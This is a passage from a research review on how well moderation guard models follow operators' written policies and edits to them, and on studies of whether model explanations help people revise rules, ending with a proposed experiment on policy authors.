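| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |

A model's paired score counts a pair only if its verdicts under both policies are right. If its errors were independent, that score would be roughly its accuracy squared. For GPT-5.4 that is 46, almost exactly what it scored. For GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning, it is about 27, but the guard scored 3.2. It must usually have given the same verdict under both policies, which is right for only one of them. An operator who edited a rule for a guard like this would change few of its verdicts.

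PolicyShiftGuard, the model that Song and colleagues trained on such pairs, did much better, but its accuracy fell from 86.3% on the kinds of policies it had trained on to 69.9% on unfamiliar ones. The lower figure is more relevant to an operator because a new rule is unfamiliar to every guard.

Reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the paired score of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per answer from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. When Song and colleagues trained their own 7B model to reason before answering, its average F1 after the first stage of training was 64.0, compared with 72.9 for a version that gave only the answer. The officer therefore can't assume that a guard with a readable trace will also follow her edit.

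All this concerns images, and newer models may do better. *SafePyramid* tested ten leading general models and five guards on conversations and also found them far from reliable, especially when rules depended on one another or the policy defined a new concept. The new Rule 1 raises both problems because it defines "a way to contact someone" and has an exception and a priority clause. These edits make the rule clearer to people but may be the hardest kind for a guard to follow.

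Vendors have started to publish scores for this ability, which they call steerability. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* defines it as following each customer's own stance on the same content instead of applying a fixed list of harms. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports scores of 0.777 for GPT-5.4, 0.766 for the company's own CoPE-B-S1, 0.516 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.045 for Llama Guard 4. The benchmark is Zentropi's own and the announcement promotes its model, so CoPE-B-S1's close second place deserves some caution. Llama Guard 4's very low score is more believable, because Song and colleagues independently found the same thing.

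The scores suggest that steerability is different from ordinary accuracy. In a separate test by Zentropi, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model gpt-oss-120b had the same average F1 of 0.75, but gpt-oss-120b scored much higher on steerability, at 0.724.

None of these benchmarks includes Rule 1, so the officer should run a small version of the paired test herself. She changes "includes a username" to "does not include a username", removes the photo-app example, and runs the guard on ten messages that offer usernames, once under each version. The verdicts should flip. If none do, the definition may still help human readers, but she needs a different guard to enforce it.

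### Detailed rules and open ones

The original Rule 1 had six words, and the new one is more than 25 times as long. The extra detail has reasonable support. Exceptions reduced over-flagging in the Bluesky study, and short descriptions removed about half of the measured ambiguity in the r/AskReddit test. OpenAI also says that imprecise rules cause inconsistent enforcement.

O'Herlihy and Català nevertheless defend ambiguity in Reddit's rules as a deliberate feature that lets moderators use their judgement in new situations without constant rewriting of the rules. They also argue that overly specific policies can create loopholes.

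A tutor who reads the new definition may notice that it doesn't mention video-call links. The old rule would have left him unsure whether a link was a contact detail, but now he can argue that it isn't one because the list omits it. A guard may reason in the same way. The word "includes" is meant to keep the list open, and the statement of purpose supports that reading, but a guard that reads too literally could miss both.

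O'Herlihy and Català don't test this claim. A vague rule gives a tutor no list to exploit, but one of their results suggests that it also makes a bad justification harder to reject. Subjective rules accounted for 74% of the badly justified decisions that their checks missed, compared with 50% of those the checks caught.

Reddit's moderators know their communities and can discuss a hard case, so an open rule leaves the decision with people the community has some reason to trust. When a guard enforces the same rule automatically, whichever model the company happens to use makes the decision. O'Herlihy and Català largely avoid this problem by proposing that people review decisions in communities whose rules are too ambiguous for their targets, and this review makes open wording much easier to defend.

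Review takes time, though. If the tutoring company referred 1% of its weekly messages to staff and each took five minutes, that would be more than eight hours of work a week, and students would be waiting for their messages. The officer would do best to write detailed rules for cases that keep coming up, such as usernames and helplines, and leave the wording open for rare ones that a person can review, such as the café. Usernames come up too often to review, and the answer is nearly always the same.

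### The people under the rule

Neumann and colleagues worry that communities will rephrase their rules to suit a model's misreadings, and there is already a commercial example. When Zentropi replaced its older guard with CoPE-B-A4B, F1 rose slightly on average but fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on sexual content. Zentropi says customers can address the drop by writing a policy that better matches their own labelled examples. It also warns that policies tuned for the old model may need different phrasing. This is reasonable technical advice, and a good reason to rerun the regression set whenever the model changes. But it means a platform might reword its rules even though nobody there had changed their mind about anything.

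Neumann and colleagues also have a broader objection. They see moderation as a way for a community to govern itself, partly through appeals and gradual changes in its norms. Volunteers who stop applying the rules lose the knowledge that made them good at writing rules. A model can't take responsibility for a verdict, so someone else has to hear the appeal. Better testing doesn't solve these problems, and they say explicitly that technical evaluation doesn't guarantee good governance.

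They also point out that a platform's policy in a prompt is only one of several layers of instructions. Models are supposed to rank their developer's instructions above the operator's, so an instruction the platform can't see may override its policy.

These arguments apply more strongly to a self-governing forum than to a tutoring company, whose users never wrote the rules. Still, the officer's tests have the limitation Neumann and colleagues describe. The guard can get a perfect score on the regression set by matching the staff's decisions, even if those decisions are unfair to tutors and students.

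Users can read a written policy, unlike the boundary that a trained classifier learns. The company can publish the text that the guard reads, number each version, record why it changed, and store the version number with every verdict. A tutor can then look up the wording that applied on the day and argue that it didn't cover the message. For example, the tutor who sent the photo-app message did so under the old Rule 1 and has a good case against any penalty based on the new definition.

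This works only if the published text and the guard's text are the same. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators prefer to keep their prompts secret to make them harder to get around, and a company responsible for children might reasonably want to keep a list of known tricks secret too. It could publish the rule, the definition and the exceptions, and keep only some examples private. To check that the private examples don't add new rules, the company could ask someone who has seen only the public text to label the regression set. If the guard blocks a message that this person would allow, the company is probably enforcing something it hasn't told its users.

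Publication also makes appeals more useful. Suppose several students object that the ban on swapping usernames stops them from arranging to revise together, and the company agrees that the ban is too broad. The officer changes the gold labels, then the rule, and records the reason. The regression set would not have revealed this problem, because its labels marked blocking those messages as correct.

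## Studies of people revising rules with a model's help

The fictional safeguarding officer labels messages before she sees the verdicts, tests each diagnosis, and never gets tired. Real policy authors have less time and patience. A trace may contain the right clue about Rule 1, but the clue helps only if the author notices it, trusts it no more than it deserves, and writes a better rule. We need experiments on people to find out whether authors do this.

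Most of the relevant studies concern co-specification, in which people and a model work out together what a rule should say. The model can supply test cases, draft wording, and verdicts under each draft, and the people supply the intention. For example, a verdict on a shared document might make the officer realise that she never decided whether tutors may use shared documents, and she and the model then work out a clause. Co-specification doesn't include having a model shorten a rule she has already settled, which is only editing.

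### What users of the tools produced

For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) first observed 19 workshops over 15 weeks in early 2024, working with OpenAI. In the workshops, nine mental health specialists drafted rules for a chatbot's replies to people seeking help. They spent a lot of time on wording but had no model on which to test what their rules did. One said that a rule that looks good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

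The tool they then built, PolicyPad, puts a shared document beside a model that follows the current draft. Writers can rerun a set of example conversations after each change. They can also correct one of the model's replies by hand, and a second model then proposes a rule that would produce replies like the corrected one.

To evaluate PolicyPad, Feng and colleagues recruited 22 experts in mental health and law, five of whom had taken part in the workshops. In eight small groups, the experts spent 25 minutes drafting with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler version, which had the same document and model but no built-in conversations or checklist of drafting goals. Of the rules they wrote with PolicyPad, 40 (52%) were novel, compared with 10 (18%) of those they wrote with the simpler version. A rule counted as novel if it added something to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles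 and to the results of earlier workshops with lawyers. For example, one group of lawyers wrote that a model should answer questions about what a person can do, but refer the person to a lawyer for questions about what they should do.

Novel rules aren't necessarily good, and when the experts rated another group's rules for importance and for whether they agreed with them, the typical score was 4 out of 5 with either tool, with no significant differences. Feng and colleagues didn't test the finished rules on conversations the groups hadn't seen. The experts accepted every rule that the model proposed from their corrections, including some that one of them described as not quite right. They may have done so because the proposals were good starting points, or because they trusted the model too much.

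An older tool, Policy Projector, helps policy writers find cases their rules don't cover (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024, *Policy Maps*). It displays a model's inputs and outputs as points on a map, with similar cases close together. Writers define concepts such as "graphic violence" and combine them into if-then rules. Twelve Apple employees who worked on AI safety policy each spent an hour using the tool to write rules for an imaginary feature that summarises emails and texts.

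The 12 participants wrote 24 rules, and 11 found the tool helpful for writing them. By looking at cases, one expert participant noticed that blocking summaries of violent messages went too far, because it could hide a threat from its target. The participant wrote a rule that added a warning instead.

Four of the 12 participants found no gaps in an existing list of harms before they used the map, while all 12 found gaps with it. But everyone used the map second, so the extra time may have helped. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't reliably measure differences in outcomes. The tool's classifier gave a written rationale for each match, but the results don't separate the effect of these rationales from that of the map or the suggested concepts.

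In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues at IBM (2026) worked on helping lawyers and engineers agree on a policy's wording. In their format, each policy lists what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. The second list seems particularly useful against overreach, because policy writers have to state what they want to allow. If the officer had had to write such a list for Rule 1, they might have thought of public helplines.

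Five employees discussed 102 draft policies, and a sixth, who had real authority in the company, decided which to approve. They merged duplicates and regrouped risks, leaving 80 policies. In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote a policy from scratch. They understood the format easily, although they copied the files into Word to edit them. Removing duplicates was probably an improvement, but the trials had no comparison group, and nobody tested whether the 80 policies worked better than the original 102. The model was mainly used later, to generate training data from the approved policies, so this is a weak example of co-specification.

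Lee and Kahng (2025) ran a controlled comparison in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. They first interviewed practitioners, one of whom had spent two months adjusting prompts before deciding that "at some point we just had to settle". Their tool suggests inputs that the current instructions might handle badly. When the model gets one wrong, the user marks it and writes a short reason, and the tool generates similar cases to label. Every label goes into a growing test set.

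Sixteen people tried the tool and a baseline. With the tool, they wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets, and Lee and Kahng report that the model's behaviour matched participants' intentions better. How well the model matched their intentions is more relevant than their satisfaction, but the tool changed several parts of the process at once, so the improvement could have come from the extra test cases, from writing down reasons, or from comparing the model's answers before and after each change.

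### Twenty people without an answer key

High user ratings are weak evidence that a tool improves people's instructions. He, Naphade and Huang showed this in *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) by measuring both the ratings and the improvement. They recruited 20 people, nearly all graduate students, who knew language models well but mostly hadn't used them to label data. Each person wrote instructions for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale, aiming for labels that matched their own judgement.

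Participants wrote a first set of instructions, looked at the resulting labels, and revised the instructions at least four times, with no gold labels to check against. At the end of the session, each participant labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers used those labels to score every version of that person's instructions.

Average accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 55.3% after four revisions. Nine people improved, ten got worse, and one stayed the same. Yet on a seven-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction with the system's performance 6.35 on average, and its help in improving their instructions 6.40. Without gold labels, they couldn't tell whether their revisions had improved accuracy.

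The number of tweets they saw may have mattered. Six of the ten people who saw 50 tweets in each round improved, compared with three of the ten who saw only 10. People who saw fewer tweets also tended to be more satisfied with their results, although that difference was not significant. Similarly, an officer who rewrites Rule 1 after reading two bad verdicts could feel she has improved the rule when she has only fitted it to those two messages.

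### Did explanations help them revise?

He and colleagues also varied whether participants could see GPT-4o's explanation for each label. This makes their experiment the closest published test of whether a model's explanations help people write better instructions. The results favour the group without explanations on accuracy, but not on every measure:

| | Explanations shown | No explanations |
|---|---|---|
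| People | 8 | 12 |
| People whose accuracy improved by the end | 2 | 7 |
| Average accuracy of first instructions | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Average accuracy after four revisions | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Average accuracy at the end of the session | 56.3% | 53.5% |
| People whose squared error improved by the end | 4 | 5 |

Squared error grows with a label's distance from the right one, so calling a very negative tweet "negative" adds less error than calling it "positive". On this measure, half of the people with explanations improved, compared with five of the 12 without. Average squared error rose slightly in both groups.

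Even the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. If explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as two of eight against seven of 12 would occur about 20% of the time (Fisher's exact test). He and colleagues found a significant upward trend in accuracy among people without explanations, of about one percentage point per round (*p* = 0.027). But this was one of eight such tests, and a trend in one group doesn't show that the two groups differed.

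The groups compared also weren't quite the ones He and colleagues had assigned at random. Each condition started with ten people, but two who could have used explanations chose not to, one from the start and one after the first round, and the researchers counted both in the group without explanations. If both improved, then four of the ten people originally assigned to have explanations improved, compared with five of the ten assigned to go without, which is almost no difference. If neither did, the split was two against seven. People who turn explanations off may also differ from those who keep them on, for example by being more confident in their own judgement.

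People with explanations also started eight percentage points higher. He et al. attribute this to chance, since participants wrote their first instructions before seeing any explanations. A group that starts unusually high by luck will tend to fall back, which could account for some of its decline.

The explanations may also have influenced the gold labels, because participants labelled their 50 tweets at the end. If the explanations drew people towards GPT-4o's way of rating tweets, their gold labels would have agreed more with all of GPT-4o's labels, including those based on their first instructions. The first instructions would then look more accurate than they would have against the person's original judgement.

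There is some evidence that a model's explanations can pull people towards its behaviour. People who saw explanations agreed more with one another in their final labels (average kappa 0.33, compared with 0.19 in the other group). They also changed their labelling rules less between rounds, though the difference was significant on only one of two measures of similarity (*p* = 0.031). He et al. conclude that the model led people to align with its behaviour, instead of people bringing the model into line with theirs.

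The experiment provides no evidence that explanations improve accuracy, and weak evidence that they may reduce it. Participants still wanted explanations. One said they gave "some insights to modify my rules", while others found them too long.

Explanations might also be more useful to a policy author than to people rating tweets. The officer has a purpose she can state, while the raters had mostly their own taste. If she has gold labels, she can read only the traces for messages the guard got wrong. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, whose explanations may be better. He and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items before starting. They suggest that the tool then hide those labels and show only a score, so that people can measure their progress without feeling bound by their early judgements.

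### Experts judge the cases that divide models

Zeyu He, Ting-Hao Huang and other researchers returned to the problem in 2026, in the study that used vote entropy to find contested cases. They worked with two education experts who were developing a codebook for labelling transcripts of online maths tutoring. The codebook had 29 labels for what a tutor is doing, such as giving a hint or praising a student's method, and a tutor's message could also receive no label.

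Six models from different companies applied the first version of the codebook to 6,595 tutor messages. The messages on which they disagreed most became the raw material for three ways of using the experts' time:

- **Checking revisions.** A model proposed changes to the codebook after reading the contested messages and the six models' labels and rationales. The experts accepted, rejected or edited each change.
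- **Answering questions.** A model looked for recurring ambiguities and wrote six questions about each of 12 labels, such as how to tell a label from one that models often confused with it. The experts answered without seeing the transcripts or the models' rationales, and a model revised the codebook from their answers.
- **Labelling with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 contested messages and explained every choice, without seeing any model's answer. A model then revised the codebook from the labels and explanations.

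The researchers tested each codebook by having the same six models use it to label 4,032 other messages, for which the experts had already agreed on gold labels:

| Codebook | Time per expert on the revision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | None | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked changes to 12 labels, the rest stayed as they were | 53 minutes | 52.0% |
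| Experts checked changes to 12 labels, a model revised the rest | 53 minutes | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions (four versions) | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled messages and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | About 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

Checking a model's proposals achieved almost nothing. The proposals were based on evidence of where the codebook was unclear, but the model had no evidence of how the experts wanted to resolve each ambiguity, so its revisions were guesses. The same would happen if guards disagreed about usernames and a model responded by adding "Usernames are not contact details" to Rule 1. The sentence is clear and would stop the disagreement, but a busy officer might approve it without remembering the photo app.

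When the experts labelled messages themselves, they had to decide before a model wrote anything. The gain was largest for the labels models disagreed on most. On the ten hardest labels, weighted F1, which gives common labels more influence, rose from 0.295 with the first codebook to 0.568. The experts' own final codebook scored 0.429.

In preliminary tests, He and colleagues also found that models were bad at guessing what the experts wanted. They took 336 messages on which the two experts had initially disagreed, gave each expert's label to a separate copy of GPT-4o, and had the two copies debate. The copies' conclusions matched what the experts had eventually agreed on in only 52.1% of cases, and in 47.6% when each copy also received a persona based on the expert's doctoral thesis. Automatic methods for revising the codebook without expert labels lowered accuracy on a separate test from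 55.0% to between 48.7% and 51.5%. These tests used the first codebook, and the debates used an old model, but a better model would still lack information that only the experts had.

The officer could copy the successful method without much work. She would collect 60 messages that several guards classify differently, label them, and write a sentence explaining each label. For the photo-app message she might write, "He is telling her where to find him, and we couldn't see what they said there." A model could turn these reasons into a definition, which she would then test on held-out messages. She should also check that a fifteen-year-old can understand the definition, because He and colleagues warn that a codebook that works well for models may be harder for people to use.

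Questions may be better for discovering issues an operator hasn't considered. The two experts gave the questions 7 out of 7 for raising important distinctions that were new to them, compared with 5.5 for labelling messages and 5 for checking revisions. But they also rated the questions as the most mentally demanding (7, compared with 3.5 for labelling).

### What the expert study leaves open

The study doesn't show that three hours can replace six months of work. The experts had already finished the original project, during which they agreed on the 4,032 gold labels, so their explanations could draw on what they had learned. An officer writing her first policy would have less to draw on, and might give reasons that she rejects a few days later.

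The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the experts' final codebook. The experts didn't revisit a message's agreed label when the codebook changed, so some gold labels may reflect decisions that the final codebook had since refined. The final codebook was also partly a record for human readers, but the researchers scored it only on how well models could apply it.

Some of the differences between the three methods may come from the study's design. Checking took less than a third as long as the other methods, so the experts might have achieved more by checking for three hours. Both experts used the methods in the same order and did labelling last, when they had the most practice. For checking, the researchers also picked a different set of 12 labels, including the four on which the models disagreed most. The number of labels that a model could revise ranged from 12 to 30.

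These differences make the exact ranking uncertain, but they cast less doubt on the conclusion that checking is a poor use of time. The experts' 53 minutes added only 0.6 points to what a model had achieved alone, even in the better of the two versions.

The study provides much less evidence on whether authors should read traces. The models' rationales went to the model that proposed revisions or looked for ambiguities, and no condition had the experts simply read them. The most successful method chose messages using only the six models' votes and showed no rationales to the experts or the revising model.

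In one comparison, accuracy was 56.2% when the revising model received only the experts' answers, and 55.2% when it also received the contested messages and the models' labels and rationales. Replacing the raw material with a summary of recurring ambiguities raised accuracy to 58.0%, and letting the model also revise other labels that the answers mentioned raised it to 60.5%. The differences are small, and a person might use rationales differently, but the results suggest that a short description of what many raw traces have in common may be more useful than the traces themselves.

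The labels themselves also stayed almost the same throughout the project. A moderation policy often needs a new rule, as when the officer discovers that tutors can hint at contact details. The study doesn't test whether labelling contested messages would reveal that a rule is missing.

### How explanations affect people's judgement

Research on AI advice suggests that traces could both help and harm. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to the system. Explanations seem like a remedy, since a person who can read bad reasoning should be able to reject it.

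Bansal and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed an explanation for the mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly describes explanations as reducing over-reliance when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

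In the experiment most relevant to a policy author, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*) had 752 people predict whether job candidates would be hired, with advice from a Gemini model. In the second half, participants also saw a personality score for each candidate, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it. Participants made their own prediction first, then saw the model's recommendation and made a final one.

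| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, without the extra score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, with the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in all three groups used the extra information, but those who read the model's reasoning benefited from it less. Shorter reasoning didn't solve this. Greater trust in the model slightly improved accuracy when the model and the person had the same information, because the model was better at the task, but it was a disadvantage when people knew something the model didn't.

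A policy author is usually in that second position. Her intention is like the personality score, because the guard has access only to the part she has written down. The effect was modest, and the participants were members of the public making hiring predictions for small payments, so a safeguarding officer might hold to her view more firmly. But the reasoning influenced participants even though they had already committed to an answer, so labelling messages in advance only partly protects the officer.

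The format of the explanation may matter too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with a model's help. When the model was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time if it gave only its label and 75% of the time if it also gave written reasoning. Across both groups, written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant words in the text had no notable effect. A guard that highlights "same name" in the photo-app message might direct the officer's attention with less risk of persuading her to accept a wrong decision.

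Richer explanations don't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Richer displays made people follow the advice more often but didn't detectably help them override wrong advice. Following advice more often can still raise overall accuracy if the AI is usually right, but it is little use to an author who is reading a trace because the verdict was wrong.

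Lee and Kahng cite more encouraging work by Kulesza and colleagues on "explanatory debugging", in which explanations helped people understand how a system worked and correct it more effectively. This is closer to what the officer is doing, because she wants to repair something and not just accept or reject a verdict. But those systems were simple text classifiers whose explanations could show which words had actually affected the result, while a guard's trace is not guaranteed to show what led to its verdict.

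Claims in a trace also differ in how hard they are to check. The officer can check a claim about Rule 1's wording in seconds, but checking a claim about what caused the verdict takes repeated runs. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, she is much more likely to accept a false claim about the cause than one about the wording. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on policy authors.

### The missing experiment

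No published study seems to have given policy authors a guard's traces and measured whether their rules improved. *Prompting in the Dark* varied the explanations but gave people no gold labels and no operator's policy. The codebook study had experts and gold labels, but the experts didn't read the rationales. A direct test would vary the explanations shown to experts who also have gold labels.

The researchers would begin with a policy that works well and plant faults in it. This solves a problem with real policies, which is that nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with them. For a tutoring company, the materials might include these rules:

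| Original rule | Version the author receives | Fault | Held-out message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Users may not share a private person's contact details." | "Users may not share contact details." | Overreach | A student posts a museum's booking line |
| "Tutors may not offer, request or arrange payment outside the platform." | "Tutors may not offer payment outside the platform." | Loophole | A tutor asks a parent for cash |
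| "Tutors may not message a student after the student cancels." | "Tutors may not message students after they cancel." | Ambiguity | A tutor cancels, then writes to apologise |
| "Users may not share usernames." | The same rule | None, but the guard passes some usernames | A student posts a gaming username |

A study must include a rule that is already clear and needs no change, because a persuasive trace might convince an author to rewrite it anyway. If every rule were faulty, authors would score well by editing whatever the trace mentions.

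Every author would receive the company's purpose, the altered policy, and the same set of messages with gold labels and the guard's verdicts. The researchers would then assign authors at random to one of three conditions:

1. **Verdicts only.** The author sees where the guard and the gold labels disagree, and has to work out why.
2. **Verdicts with traces.** The author also sees the guard's reasoning for each verdict.
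3. **Verdicts with contrasting traces.** The author sees two traces for each message, one arguing that it breaks the policy and one that it doesn't.

Contrasting traces might reduce over-reliance because the author can't accept both. For the museum's booking line, one trace would rely on Rule 1 covering all contact details, and the other would rely on a limit that isn't in the text. Comparing them shows which words are missing. But a model can construct an argument for almost anything, so the contrast might also make clear rules look doubtful, and authors would have twice as much to read.

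Everyone should have the same total time, including reading time. Otherwise, a benefit from traces might only reflect longer work, which is a difficulty with the codebook study. The researchers would score four things:

- the share of planted faults that the author found and correctly identified;
- the number of sound rules that the author changed unnecessarily;
- the guard's errors on held-out messages under the revised policy, with harmless messages blocked and harmful messages missed counted separately;
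- how accurately people who had never seen the original policy could apply the revised one.

The researchers should count missed violations and false alarms separately because an author can close a loophole by making a rule far too broad. They need human readers because wording that corrects one guard's recurring error might confuse tutors and students. They should also test the revised policies on a second guard, since the guard that produced the traces may not be the one that enforces the policy.

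The experiment would need many more people than most of the existing studies. Suppose authors who see only verdicts find 40% of the planted faults on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between authors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63

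Here 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Three groups would therefore need about 190 authors in total. With groups of 8 and 12, *Prompting in the Dark* could reliably detect only increases of about 26 points or more.

It would be worth the extra cost to add a fourth group of authors, who would see comments from a model that had read the policy and the messages but had not produced the verdicts. If they did as well as the authors who saw the guard's traces, an operator could use a fast model for decisions and ask any capable model for possible readings of a rule. If the authors who saw the guard's traces did better, those traces would contain useful information about its verdicts that another model couldn't supply from the same text.

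A disadvantage of planted faults is that the author has to revise a policy to fit somebody else's intention. A person given a written purpose may change her mind less, or care less, than an officer who has to answer for the result. The researchers could follow up with a smaller trial at real companies, where authors label their own messages before and after revising. Changes in those labels would show whether the traces had helped authors express what they wanted or had changed what they wanted.
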